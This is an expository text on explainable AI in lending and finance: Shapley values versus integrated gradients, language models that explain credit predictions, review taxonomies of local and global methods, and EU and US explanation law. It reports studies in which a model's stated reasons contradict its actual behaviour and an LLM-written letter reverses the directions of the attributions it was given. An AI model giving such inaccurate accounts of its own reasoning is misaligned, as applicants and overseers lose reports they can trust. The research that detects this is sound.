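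They agree here because both split the interaction 20DM equally, but they can differ. Suppose a lender's maximum loan is the smaller of two limits, and one applicant has an income limit of €100,000 and a property limit of €300,000. Starting from zero for both, integrated gradients attribute the whole €100,000 to the income limit, because it is the smaller limit all along the line. Shapley values give each limit €50,000. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give the same example in abstract form, consider the choice between the two results somewhat subjective.

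Yes/no variables create a further difficulty. Suppose the lender's network actually computed

risk = 5 + 10D + 5M + 20DM²

This gives the same risk as the original formula for all four types of applicant, because 0² is 0 and 1² is 1. The Shapley values stay at 20 for debt and 15 for the missed payment, but integrated gradients change to 16.7 and 18.3, so the missed payment replaces debt as the leading reason. The change comes entirely from predictions for impossible applicants with a fraction of a missed payment. For credit files with many yes/no entries, Shapley values are the safer choice if the lender has enough computing power for the extra calculation.

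Integrated gradients give identical attributions for any two networks whose outputs match on every possible input, including fractional values, however the networks are built. Path-dependent TreeSHAP can give different values for two trees whose outputs always match. But like other gradient methods, integrated gradients fail on decision trees, where they would give every variable an attribution of zero, so they are best described as model-class-specific.

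Sundararajan and colleagues argued that, among methods that add up gradients along a single path, only integrated gradients always treats interchangeable variables equally. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they prove four new versions under different assumptions. Such proofs do not specify the baseline, so a lender still has to choose one.

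### Explaining a language model's prediction

With a language model, the inputs to explain are usually words. An analyst with access to the network can calculate integrated gradients for each word. An analyst who can only query it can remove words and see how the output changes, but Tan and Kok point out that this often produces nonsense. Removing "losses" from "losses dropped by 16%" leaves words that mean something quite different.

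Even accurate attributions can be hard to interpret when the meaning depends on a combination of words. Suppose a model gives a sentiment score of −0.5 to "losses" alone, −0.5 to "dropped" alone, +0.5 to the two together and 0 to an empty text. Each word lowers the score by 0.5 if it comes first and raises it by 1 if it comes second, so each has a Shapley value of +0.25. These positive values come from the combination of the two words, as with the 20 points in the credit model, but a reader might think that "losses" raises the score by itself.

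Removing whole sentences leaves more natural text. *FinLLM-KG* (2026) does this to explain a language model that scores company news for a trading strategy. The model reads each article together with facts retrieved from the company's annual report. KernelSHAP estimates how much each sentence contributed to the score. The researchers could calculate exact Shapley values for the retrieved facts, because four facts have only 16 combinations. Both explanations are local and need only queries to the model.

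AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, applied a query-only SHAP method to language models that predicted whether Lending Club borrowers would repay. Without training the models on the loans, they gave each one 21 facts about a loan and asked for a probability. Gemma 2, the best of the three models, had an AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.73 for boosted trees (0.5 is no better than chance). Each explanation took about 440 model calls, so they explained only 250 loans.

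All three language models relied most on the loan's grade, whereas the boosted trees relied most on its sub-grade. This difference may not mean much, because the sub-grade is a finer version of the grade. A more revealing difference is that a higher interest rate lowered the language models' estimates of repayment but raised those of the boosted trees. The trees had learned from the loans what the rate added to the other 20 facts, while the language models may have used the general idea that expensive loans are risky.

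### The model's own reasons

A language model can also generate explanations of its own predictions. AlMarri and colleagues asked each model for a short explanation of each prediction, which would be local. They separately asked whether each variable helps an application, hurts it or makes no difference, which is a global question because it concerns no particular borrower. All three models answered that a higher debt-to-income ratio makes repayment less likely. But in Gemma's predictions, high ratios had positive SHAP values, so the stated rule did not match the model's behaviour.

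The SHAP values were rough estimates because they were computed from only four random orderings per borrower. The three models were also small ones from 2024, and current models' explanations of their own estimates may be more accurate. A lender can check a stated reason directly. If the stated reason for a low estimate is the borrower's debt ratio, the lender can submit the same application with a lower ratio and see whether the estimate rises.

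Whether a language model's stated reasons for its output count as model-specific depends on which of the two definitions is used. They are model-agnostic by access, since anyone who can query the model can ask for them, but specific to language models by coverage, because only a model that generates text can provide them.

Other researchers look inside the network for features and circuits. Features are patterns of activity that correspond to a recognisable concept, and circuits are the connections through which features produce an output. Researchers test their findings by switching a feature off or on. In the credit model written as a network, the hidden unit h was a feature for "high debt and a missed payment". Saying that the network contains this unit is a global explanation, while saying that the unit added 20 points to the refused applicant's risk is a local one. This work needs full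 access to the network, and an analyst has to repeat it for each new model.

### Language models that explain other models

Language models can also be used for a separate task, writing explanations of another model's predictions. A lender might calculate SHAP values for its boosted trees and use a language model to turn them into a letter. The explanation in the letter is local or global depending on which SHAP values it reports. The language model does not need to query the credit model, so the letter can be only as accurate as those values.

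Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk Models?*, compared giving a language model an explanation to report with asking it to work out the reasons itself. They trained a logistic regression and boosted trees on 39,239 Lending Club loans with 24 variables. When they gave three commercial language models a ranking of the variables and asked them to return it, the only error in 3,000 answers was "Past 2 Months" instead of "Past 2 Years" in a variable's name. But the answers were lists, so the test did not show whether the models would describe the variables correctly in sentences.

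They then withheld the ranking and asked the language models to name the four most important variables, given an applicant's data, the predicted risk and the actual outcome. The table shows the average share of the correct four that the models named. Choosing at random would give 0.17.

| Language model | Logistic regression, no examples | Logistic regression, two examples | Boosted trees, no examples | Boosted trees, two examples |
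|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.06 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Newer language models would probably not do much better without examples, because the task provides too little information. Someone who knows only that an applicant with high debt and a missed payment has a 40% risk cannot tell how much each fact contributed. The language models had to guess from general knowledge about credit. Two worked examples helped more with the logistic regression, whose coefficients are the same for every applicant, than with the boosted trees.

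A fluent explanation can look convincing even if it was written without attributions. In *From XAI to Stories*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) had language models write 660 explanations of forecasts of a household's electricity use. Two language models graded the explanations from 1 to 5. The average grade for accuracy was 4.53 when the writer had SHAP values, 4.57 with LIME and 4.49 with neither. Grades like these are a poor way to check whether a letter matches the attributions, and comparing each claim in the letter with the attributions is much more reliable.

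### The August 2026 audit

Pratama and Tseng (August 2026) made such a comparison in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*. Their system, trained on a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications, combined four boosted-tree models and a neural network, and explained its predictions with an average of SHAP and LIME values. Phi-2, a small language model, then wrote the explanation in prose. The prompt contained the applicant's details, the predicted risk, the four strongest local factors with their directions, and lists of variables that mattered generally. The researchers set Phi-2 to always pick the most probable next word, so the same prompt would give the same text.

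They checked the text in three ways:

- **Membership:** every factor it names must be among those supplied.
- **Direction:** it must state correctly whether each factor raised or lowered the risk.
- **Coverage:** it must mention the strongest factor.

In the one audited case published, the applicant was a 34-year-old renter who earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The predicted risk of default was 94%.

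| Factor | Attribution | Generated text |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | +0.330 | Not mentioned |
| Renting | Positive | Raises risk |
| Business venture | −0.072 | Raises risk |
| Income | −0.057 | Raises risk |
| Age | −0.009 | Raises risk |

The text failed all three checks. It gave the wrong direction for three of the four factors it named, left out the loan amount, and included age, which was not one of the four factors supplied. The prompt gave no direction for age, so only the errors on income and the venture contradict the prompt.

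Pratama and Tseng suggest that what the language model had learned about credit in general, such as that new ventures are risky, overrode the data. This is plausible, but they did not test it. They also blame unstable attributions, because income had the same sign for only 53% of applicants, but this argument is weak. In the credit model, the debt ratio has a positive Shapley value for half of all applicants and a negative one for the other half, simply because half have high debt. A change of sign between applicants does not explain why a language model would reverse the sign it was given for one of them.

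Pratama and Tseng acknowledge that one case cannot show how often such errors occur. Phi-2 is also far weaker than current language models. But their remedy takes little effort and would suit any model. The lender runs the three checks on every text and sends a standard template if the text fails any of them. Checking is even easier if the language model first returns a list of factors and directions, as in Geng and colleagues' test, and software builds the sentences from that list.

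The checks cannot correct the attributions themselves. SHAP and LIME agreed on eight of the ten most important variables overall but ranked them quite differently, so averaging the two produced an order that neither method gave. SHAP ranked a previous default sixteenth of 17 variables, perhaps because the loan's grade already reflected it. A letter could therefore report the attributions accurately without mentioning the default that had lowered the applicant's grade.

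### When the model belongs to a vendor

A lender that accesses a model only through a vendor's interface can submit inputs and read outputs. Arsenault and colleagues note that even a simple linear model is a black box to its users if the owner withholds the coefficients. The table shows how this restriction affects the methods in this section.

| Method | What it explains | What the analyst needs | Models it covers | Possible with queries alone |
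|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | One input, though papers often average them | The network's internals | Networks with attention | No |
| Integrated gradients | One input | Gradients | Models with continuous output | Only by approximation, for numeric inputs |
| Shapley values for words or sentences | One input | Queries | Any model that reads text | Yes |
| Stated reasons | One decision or a general tendency | Queries | Language models | Yes |
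| Features and circuits | The network's mechanism, or its role in one output | Internals and the ability to change them | Neural networks | No |
| SHAP values in prose | Whatever the SHAP values explain | The SHAP values | Any model with SHAP values | Yes |

For numeric inputs, the lender can approximate a gradient by changing one input slightly and dividing the change in the output by the change in the input. This does not work if the interface returns only "approve" or "refuse", because a small change will rarely alter the decision.

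Queries also cost money and take time. At 440 calls per applicant, explaining 10,000 refusals would take 4.4 million calls. Many language models give slightly different answers to the same question, so the lender may have to repeat each query and average the results to avoid mistaking random variation for the effect of a variable. If the vendor updates the model, the lender may be unable to reproduce an explanation that an applicant disputes six months later. The lender should therefore record the model version and save the outputs behind each explanation.

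These limits matter much less if the lender uses the vendor's language model only to write letters, because the lender still has full access to its own credit model and can compare every letter with the attributions. Confidentiality may be the greater obstacle, since Tan and Kok note that privacy rules can keep financial institutions from using cloud services. A lender can avoid both problems by running a model with downloadable weights on its own computers, as AlMarri and colleagues did with four graphics processors. It can then inspect the model's attention weights, gradients and internal features.

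## How financial reviews classify the same methods

Most reviews of explainable AI in finance sort methods by scope, by access or by both, but they often label the same method differently, partly because they define the labels differently. Yeo and colleagues define a local explanation as one that gives "reasons about a particular outcome" and a global one as a "view of the underlying reasoning and mechanics of the AI model". Arsenault and colleagues, whose survey covers forecasts of financial time series, define a local explanation as one for a single prediction and a global one as "for an entire dataset". *Quant 4.0* (2023), a paper on AI in quantitative investment, describes global explanations as "applied to all samples" and local ones as "applied to part of samples".

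These definitions lead to different classifications even for the small credit model. Averaged over all applicants, a missed payment adds 15 points to the predicted risk, which an analyst can find just by querying the model. This figure is global by Arsenault and colleagues' definition, but it fits Yeo and colleagues' definition poorly because it reveals nothing about the model's mechanics. Among applicants with high debt, a missed payment adds 25 points. This cohort explanation is local by the definition in *Quant 4.0* because it covers only some applicants. *Evolutionary approaches to explainable machine learning* (2023), a paper from outside finance, also counts an explanation of a "group of inputs" as local. By Arsenault and colleagues' definitions, the cohort explanation would be neither local nor global, unless the analyst treated the high-debt applicants as a separate dataset.

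Other reviews rely less on the two distinctions. García-García, Hidalgo and Sandubete (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series*, sort methods mainly by mechanism, such as perturbing inputs or tracing contributions back through a network. The CFA Institute's *Explainable AI in Finance* (2025), a report for investment professionals, first separates interpretable models from post-hoc methods and describes SHAP and LIME as explaining "a specific, local automated prediction". Khan, Mazhar and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic explainable artificial intelligence methods in finance*, limit their review to methods that don't need access to a model's internals.

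The table compares six reviews. Each cell gives a method's scope, then its access if the review states it. The entries for Yeo and colleagues combine their descriptions of a method with their labels for studies that used it. "Post-hoc" appears where the CFA Institute gives only that label, and a dash marks a method omitted from the comparison.

| Method | Hanif | *Quant 4.0* | Yeo and colleagues | Arsenault and colleagues | García-García and colleagues | CFA Institute |
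|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Local; agnostic | Local, or global if aggregated; agnostic | Local, global or both | Both; agnostic, but TreeSHAP specific | Both; agnostic | Local |
| LIME | Local; agnostic | Local, or global if aggregated; agnostic | Local or both; agnostic | Local; agnostic | Local; agnostic | Local |
| Attention | — | — | Local; specific | Usually both; specific | Specific | Post-hoc |
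| Partial dependence | Global; agnostic | — | Global or both; agnostic | — | — | Post-hoc |
| Surrogate models | Local or global; agnostic | Local or global; agnostic | Local, global or both | Local; agnostic | Local; agnostic | Post-hoc |
| Counterfactuals | — | — | Usually local | Local | — | Post-hoc |

The reviews agree most about LIME, but two of them directly contradict each other. Arsenault and colleagues write that LIME, unlike SHAP, cannot explain a model globally. According to *Quant 4.0*, LIME and SHAP "can also serve as global explanations using aggregations". Both positions are defensible, because a single LIME fit describes one neighbourhood, but an analyst can rank variables by averaging many fits. That average is harder to interpret than an average of Shapley values because LIME's coefficients need not add up to the predictions they explain.

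### Local, global and both in Yeo and colleagues' tables

In a 2023 preprint, Yeo and colleagues report reviewing 69 papers, although their tables list 67. They recorded whether each paper's explanations were local, global or both.

| Task | Local only | Global only | Both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit evaluation | 5 | 5 | 14 | 24 |
| Financial prediction | 12 | 14 | 6 | 32 |
| Financial analytics | 3 | 6 | 2 | 11 |
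| **All** | **20** | **25** | **22** | **67** |

A third of the studies have both labels, so a scheme that allowed only one would misdescribe them. The share with both is 58% in credit evaluation and 19% in financial prediction. This difference may arise because lenders have to answer both applicants and validators, but the tables aren't enough to confirm this.

The tables have no column for model-specific and model-agnostic methods, so readers cannot use them to count the studies in each cell of a two-by-two scheme. They do separate interpretable models from post-hoc methods, but this is not a substitute because, as Yeo and colleagues point out, a post-hoc method can be either model-specific or model-agnostic. Their journal version, published in 2025, draws on more than 100 papers and breaks down 68 of them under the same headings.

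Arsenault and colleagues do record both distinctions. Their table includes 18 entries for post-hoc methods and tools:

| | Local only | Global only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-agnostic | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| Model-specific | 2 | 4 | 1 |

The cell for model-agnostic methods that are only global is empty. The first section used permutation importance as the example for that cell, but Arsenault and colleagues label the method both local and global because an analyst can perturb the inputs of one prediction or of many. They also give accumulated local effects both labels, whereas García-García and colleagues call this method global.

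### Inconsistent labels outside finance

Speith found similar disagreements in general taxonomies of explanation methods. One placed LIME among surrogate models, another under "explanation by simplification" and a third under feature importance. The first two differ only in wording, since "simplification" there means fitting a surrogate. The third is based on LIME's output, a list of feature importances read from the surrogate.

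One taxonomy classifies counterfactuals as local explanations, and another classifies them as example-based explanations. These labels are compatible because a counterfactual concerns one applicant, which makes it local, and presents a changed version of that applicant, which is a kind of example.

The classifications of integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which traces differences from a baseline back through a neural network, are harder to reconcile. One taxonomy classed integrated gradients as gradient-based and DeepLIFT as perturbation-based. Another classed integrated gradients as perturbation-based and DeepLIFT as a method that uses the network's structure. Each choice has some basis, depending on which step of the calculation is used to classify the method. Integrated gradients uses gradients but calculates them at a series of altered inputs, while DeepLIFT uses the network's layers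 but compares the input with a baseline.

### The method, its output or its use

Many disagreements between financial reviews arise because one review labels a method and another labels a study. SHAP is the clearest case. Yeo and colleagues discuss 19 studies under SHAP and its variants, and label two as local only, nine as global only and eight as both. SHAP can produce both local and global explanations, so the labels mostly reflect what each team did with the Shapley values.

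One of the nine is a 2022 study by Weng and colleagues, which used TreeSHAP to explain forecasts of healthcare share volatility. Arsenault and colleagues also describe the study, but label TreeSHAP as both local and global. The study's main conclusion, that Chinese healthcare shares were more sensitive to financial pressure than American ones, is a comparison of two cohorts, so neither review's label describes it exactly.

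A study's purpose can also affect whether a review classifies its method as model-specific or model-agnostic. Arsenault and colleagues call LIME model-agnostic, but they list one unusual version separately as model-specific. Researchers used that version to calculate the confidence of a random forest's predictions. The procedure could presumably have worked with other models, so the label seems to describe the application rather than the method.

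Yeo and colleagues classify one counterfactual study as global, possibly for a similar reason. In that study, researchers generated local counterfactuals for cash machine transactions, but used them to learn which variables affected fraud detection in general.

Labels vary most for attention. Arsenault and colleagues treat attention networks as interpretable models, and García-García and colleagues likewise call attention intrinsic, but the CFA Institute classifies attention maps as post-hoc visual explanations. The network calculates attention weights as part of its prediction, while an analyst draws and interprets the map afterwards, so the reviews are labelling different objects.

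García-García and colleagues also apply the term "intrinsic" to integrated gradients, since the method needs access to a network's internals. Arsenault and colleagues classify the method as post-hoc, which is more useful because an analyst applies it to a finished network. The need for access is a separate matter. "Intrinsic" and "model-specific" are easy to confuse because both terms describe reading an interpretable model directly.

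Some labels are probably mistakes. Arsenault and colleagues mark integrated gradients as global only, yet the formula they give explains one input relative to a baseline. They mark layer-wise relevance propagation, which also traces a prediction back to its inputs, as local only. They also label nine of the ten attention networks they list as model-specific and the other as model-agnostic, with no apparent reason for the exception.

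### The quantity or the algorithm

The survey by Arsenault and colleagues lists SHAP and TreeSHAP separately, labeling SHAP model-agnostic and TreeSHAP model-specific. These labels are correct for the algorithms, but a reader could easily conclude that a lender that switches from KernelSHAP to TreeSHAP also changes the kind of explanation it gives. The kind of explanation changes only if the lender uses TreeSHAP's path-dependent version.

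Any review limited to model-agnostic methods has the same problem. Applied strictly, that limit would include KernelSHAP and exclude TreeSHAP, although both can compute the same values. A limit based on the quantity being computed would include interventional Shapley values regardless of the algorithm used.

Hanif groups Shapley values, SHAP and LIME as local surrogates. The label clearly applies to LIME, and it is reasonable for KernelSHAP because that method fits a weighted regression. But the definition of Shapley values involves no surrogate, so the label describes one way of computing them.

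### Categories that exclude each other

Taxonomies are often drawn as trees, with each method on one branch. Speith objects that this suggests the categories are exclusive even when they overlap. Several of the taxonomies he reviewed had parallel branches for simplification, feature relevance, visual explanation and local explanation. LIME plausibly belongs on all four, because it fits a simple model near one input and usually presents the resulting feature importances as a chart.

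Two of these taxonomies also had no category for local, model-specific explanations. Speith considers this omission unfounded, since gradient-based methods often explain a single output. *Quant 4.0* has a similar gap because it divides model-agnostic explanations into local and global, but methods such as integrated gradients are local without being model-agnostic. A taxonomy needs to classify scope and access separately to cover every combination.

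A method can fit more than one category even when local versus global and model-specific versus model-agnostic are treated as separate distinctions. *A Survey of Explainable AI and Proposal for a Discipline of Explanation Engineering* (2023) treats these distinctions as the main ways to classify methods but notes that the concepts can overlap. The tables by Yeo and colleagues and by Arsenault and colleagues allow several marks per row, so they can easily show this overlap.

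*Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021), a study of automated financial advice, adds "social influence" explanations to the local and global kinds. For example, the software might tell a customer how many people with a similar profile use it. This could persuade the customer to follow the advice, but it describes the software's users rather than how the model reached its output. Such statements don't fit the scheme, and it is better to leave them out than to add a category for them.

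### What "local" means in a time series

A loan applicant is an obvious unit for a local explanation, but a forecasting model has several possible units. If a model runs on 250 trading days a year and each time forecasts the returns of 500 shares for each of the next five days, it makes 625,000 forecasts a year.

| What the explanation covers | Number of forecasts |
|---|---|
| One share, one forecast date, one day ahead | 1 |
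| One share, all dates and all five days ahead | 1,250 |
| One date, all shares and all five days ahead | 2,500 |
| One day ahead, all shares and dates | 125,000 |
| The whole year | 625,000 |

Only the first row is local in the sense of explaining one output. The next three are cohort explanations, but a portfolio manager might well call an explanation for one share "local", and an economist might say the same of one for a single date. The second row could show what usually drives the forecasts for one bank's shares, and the third could show what drove the forecasts for the whole market on the day of a crash.

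This may be why Yeo and colleagues are inconsistent about a study of a network that managed a share portfolio. They describe one of the study's charts as a "global map" of each share's importance over the trading period, but classify the study as local. The chart covers the whole portfolio, but each point on it shows the importance of one share at one time.

LIME adds a further difficulty because it needs a definition of neighbourhood. García-García and colleagues ask whether the neighbours of a point in time are the dates next to it or the dates with similar past values. For a forecast made on the first day of a market crash, the nearest dates are in the calm weeks before it, while the most similar histories may come from crashes many years earlier. Two local explanations of this forecast could therefore differ, because a surrogate fitted to the calm weeks could give volatility almost no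 weight, while one fitted to the earlier crashes could make it the main driver.

Random perturbation also works badly here because adding independent noise to each day's value can create a history that no market would produce. García-García and colleagues mention TS-MULE, a variant of LIME that divides a series into segments and perturbs the segments instead of single points.

The dates within the input can also cause confusion. A model might use the past 252 days to make one forecast, and an explanation might attribute most of that forecast to a fall in prices three days earlier. The explanation is local because it covers one forecast, whether it names a single day or the whole year. WindowSHAP, for example, groups past days into windows and gives each window a Shapley value. Longer windows make the explanation coarser, but it is still local. García-García and colleagues suggest using WindowSHAP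 to learn whether a forecast of government default reflects a year of gradual decline or a shock in the past week.

Economic data also change after publication. An early forecast of quarterly growth may be made before industrial production figures are available, so García-García and colleagues recommend tying each explanation to the data available at the time. Industrial production could have a Shapley value of zero in the first forecast and a large one in a later forecast for the same quarter. The analyst therefore needs to give the date of the forecast as well as the quarter.

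García-García and colleagues also propose tracking Shapley values over time to detect changes in the economy. If oil prices go from having almost no influence on the forecasts to dominating them, the economy may have entered a new regime. Each Shapley value is local, but the conclusion comes from comparing two periods. A single global average over both periods would hide the change.

### For and against the two-by-two scheme

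Speith criticises many taxonomies but defends simple distinctions as a starting point. He thinks newcomers can quickly understand scope, access and the distinction between interpretable models and post-hoc methods, and that these give them a reliable idea of the main technical issues. They can also add other distinctions later without rebuilding the scheme.

The scheme also helps with a first choice of method. A lender that can only query a vendor's model and has to explain one refusal needs a local, model-agnostic method. That rules out attention weights and partial dependence, and leaves a short list that includes LIME, KernelSHAP, anchors and some counterfactual searches. Reaching the same list would take much longer with a scheme that had a dozen dimensions.

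Rules about who needs which scope cause problems. Yeo and colleagues associate local explanations with customers, and global ones with developers and regulators. But a 2020 survey by Bhatt and colleagues, summarised by Arsenault and colleagues, found that companies mainly used local methods, mostly for internal purposes such as debugging. A developer who followed the rule would miss the methods that other developers use most. The labels are still useful if the analyst chooses the scope based on the question rather than the role of the person asking it.

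The case for adding a cohort category is strong in lending. Hanif gives the example of fitting a separate surrogate to each type of mortgage applicant, and classifies this as a local surrogate method. A regulator who wants to know how a model treats first-time buyers needs this kind of explanation, because one applicant is too few and an average over all borrowers could hide a problem. Calling the result "local" could lead a lender to quote it in a letter to an individual, for whom it may be wrong. Adding a cohort category is a small change that prevents this mistake.

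Speith goes further and proposes keeping scope and access but adding separate dimensions for how a method works, what it produces and how it presents the result. A method can have several labels in one dimension. LIME would then be local and model-agnostic, work by perturbation, and produce both a surrogate and a list of importances. This resolves the disagreement over LIME because reviewers no longer have to choose between the competing labels. However, Sokol and Flach's fact sheets have more than 30 dimensions, and Speith notes that a reader can no longer get an overview from so many. He suggests putting detailed classifications in a searchable database and giving newcomers a short series of questions that leads them to a suitable method.

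Lenders can also use the two questions to draw up a short list of methods, but the answers are not enough to document an explanation that someone may later dispute. By Shapley value, for example, the refused applicant's main reason is the missed payment when the reference group is all applicants, and debt when it is approved applicants. Both results are correctly labelled "local, model-agnostic". Lenders therefore need to record the reference group, the algorithm that produced the explanation, and whether the explanation concerns the risk or the decision.

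## What lenders must explain and what a local explanation can show

United States law requires lenders to tell a rejected applicant the reasons for that decision. Newer European rules also require them to explain how the decision process works, so part of the explanation has to be global.

### A refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When the customer asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had assessed her, it replied that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her even suggested that her credit standing was very good.

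The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this as a right to an explanation of how the mechanism works and of the person's own result. The first is global and the second is local. In the small credit model, a lender could provide both by writing, "We refuse everyone with a high debt ratio, and yours is high."

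The court ruled that a firm cannot meet this duty by simply sending a complex formula or by describing every step of the process in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. A complete global explanation can therefore fail the legal test. It is less clear whether a lender could send a short scorecard. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), rejects the mere communication of "an algorithm", but the judgment refers to a complex formula, and a three-line scorecard is not complex.

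The judges also suggested that the Austrian court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. Such an explanation is close to a counterfactual, but the suggestion does not mean that every counterfactual would be sufficient. In this case, one firm produced the credit profile and another company refused the contract. A scoring firm that ran the small credit model could tell the refused applicant that a low debt ratio would have reduced the risk from 40% to 10%. It could not say whether 10% would have been low enough for approval unless it knew the lender's limit.

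An explanation must also describe the procedure that the firm "actually applied" and make clear which of the person's data it used. The judgment does not mention surrogates or Shapley values, but this wording seems to exclude a surrogate that matches every decision by using the wrong variable. It also seems to exclude conditional Shapley values that attribute a decision to a credit report the model never uses.

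If a firm believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it must give the information to a supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the person may see. Under the judgment, Austria cannot deny access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is at stake. Within two weeks of the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote about it to the trade association for financial service providers.

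### Credit law in Europe and the United States

The GDPR right covers decisions that a firm makes solely by automated means. Article 18 of the new Consumer Credit Directive, Directive (EU) 2023/2225 (2023), covers any assessment of a consumer's creditworthiness that involves automated processing of personal data. It should therefore also apply when a loan officer makes the final decision with the help of a score. Article 48 of the directive requires member states to apply their national versions of the rules from 20 November 2026.

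If the consumer asks, the lender must explain the assessment, including the "logic and risks" of the automated processing and its "significance and effects on the decision". A letter that listed only the applicant's Shapley values would cover the effects but not the logic. A chart of average feature importance would cover some of the logic, but it would not show how the processing affected this applicant's decision. The consumer can also give their own view and ask the lender to review the decision.

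Another provision, Article 19 in the final text from the Council of the EU, applies when a lender rejects a credit application based on a check of a credit database. The lender must report the result of the check, which is local to the applicant, and the categories of data it considered, which may be the same for every applicant.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act similarly combines the two scopes. It grants a right to an explanation of an AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers certain high-risk uses, including credit assessments of individuals, but only where other EU law does not already provide it.

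Regulation B in the United States, by contrast, requires lenders to give specific reasons for an individual refusal, even when the model is hard to explain. The lender needs population data to select those reasons but does not have to describe how the model treats that population.

| Rule | About the single decision | About the process |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, as interpreted in 2025 | The result, and which personal data the firm used | How the mechanism works |
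| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18 | Effects on the decision | Logic and risks of the automated processing |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 19 | Result of the database check | Categories of data considered |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Main elements of the decision | Role of the AI system |
| Regulation B | Specific reasons for refusal | None |

### What supervisors expect and firms use

Financial supervisors approach explanations mainly through model risk, the danger that a bank relies on a model that is wrong or that it misunderstands. The Financial Stability Institute (FSI) reviewed model risk guidance from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Only a couple of the documents mention explainability explicitly. The others imply it, for example by expecting boards to understand models and independent validators to judge whether a model is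 conceptually sound. These requirements are mostly global, meaning that they concern the model as a whole. The FSI found that none of the guidance explicitly covers a firm's responsibility to customers affected by a model's output.

The FSI associates global explanations with developers, validators and regulators, and local ones with customers. This division no longer matches European law, which entitles customers to some of both kinds of explanation.

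The guidance differs most on models from outside vendors. The Emirates' central bank considers a model unfit for use if the firm does not fully understand it. Japan's regulator accepts validation based on the best available information. The 2011 US guidance, which regulators replaced in 2026, allowed banks to rely more on sensitivity analysis. This form of perturbation suits a bank that can only query the model.

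A 2024 survey of UK financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, cited by the FSI, found that feature importance and SHAP were the most widely used explanation methods. Half of the respondents said they only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties. The ranking does not show whether firms mostly explain single decisions or whole models, because both methods can be used for either.

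The FSI also cites an example from the International Association of Insurance Supervisors, in which an insurer uses SHAP to tell a customer that driving history had a 40% impact on the premium, vehicle type 30% and location 20%. Like the refused applicant's Shapley values, these percentages mean little without a reference group.

The FSI lists other weaknesses of explanation methods, including unfaithful or unstable results and the lack of an agreed way to check whether an explanation is correct. It still suggests that regulators might allow complex models that perform better, if firms add adequate safeguards. For models used to calculate a bank's minimum capital, regulators could limit the types of risk the models cover or set a floor under their results.

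### When an explanation rules something out

Someone who receives reasons for a refusal usually also wants to know what will happen if they pay off some debt and reapply, or make some other change to the model's input. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues ask when an explanation of one output supports any conclusion about a different input.

Everything the recipient already knows about the model, such as that it is a decision tree, defines a set of models that the lender might be using.

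1. The prediction for the applicant narrows the set to the models that give this applicant the same prediction.
2. The explanation narrows it further, to the models for which the same explanation would also be valid.
3. The researchers draw a random sample of other people and compare the combinations of predictions that the models in each of these two sets could give them.

An explanation is informative if there is some chance of drawing a sample for which the second set allows fewer combinations than the first. This means the explanation must rule out some way of treating other people that the prediction alone allowed.

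Suppose the refused applicant knows only that the lender decides based on D and M. The lender could approve or refuse the other three types of applicant in eight ways. The counterfactual "with a low debt ratio, you would have been approved" rules out four of them. It is informative because a tenth of all applicants have low debt and a missed payment, so a random sample may include one.

The result changes when variables are continuous, such as exact income, because the probability that another applicant matches the counterfactual exactly is then zero. A sufficiently complex model could approve that one combination of values and refuse all applicants with similar values, so the recipient learns the outcome for one possible applicant but cannot be certain how the model would treat anyone else.

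An explanation can rule out a few models and still be uninformative. A decision tree's gradient, for example, is zero except at its splits, so a zero gradient for one applicant rules out only trees that split exactly at that applicant's values. But for any sample, a tree without such a split could make the same predictions, so the recipient learns nothing about how the model treats people.

### Results for four kinds of explanation

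The table shows what the researchers proved for continuous data that can take any combination of values.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the recipient also knows |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function | Limits on the size of the gradient and on how fast it changes |
| Interventional Shapley values | A tree of any depth | The maximum depth |
| Anchor with precision below 1 | A tree of any depth | The maximum depth |
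| Anchor with precision of 1 | – | Nothing more |
| Counterfactual | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The maximum depth, or the maximum rate of change and the counterfactual's score |
| Closest possible counterfactual | – | Nothing more |

The proofs for gradients rely on changing a model only in a tiny area around the applicant. If the model is a straight line, its gradient and one prediction determine the whole line. But ripples only a hundredth of a percentage point high can give the line any slope at a single point while hardly changing the predictions, so the gradient there can be unrelated to them.

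Limits on complexity prevent such sudden changes. Suppose the predicted risk falls by 2 points per extra €1,000 of monthly income at the applicant's present income, and this rate can change by at most 0.5 points for each €1,000 the applicant moves away. A raise of €1,000 must then reduce the risk by 1.75 to 2.25 points. A raise of €4,000 must reduce it by 4 to 12 points, a much wider range. Without the limit on the rate's change, the gradient alone does not bound the effect of either raise.

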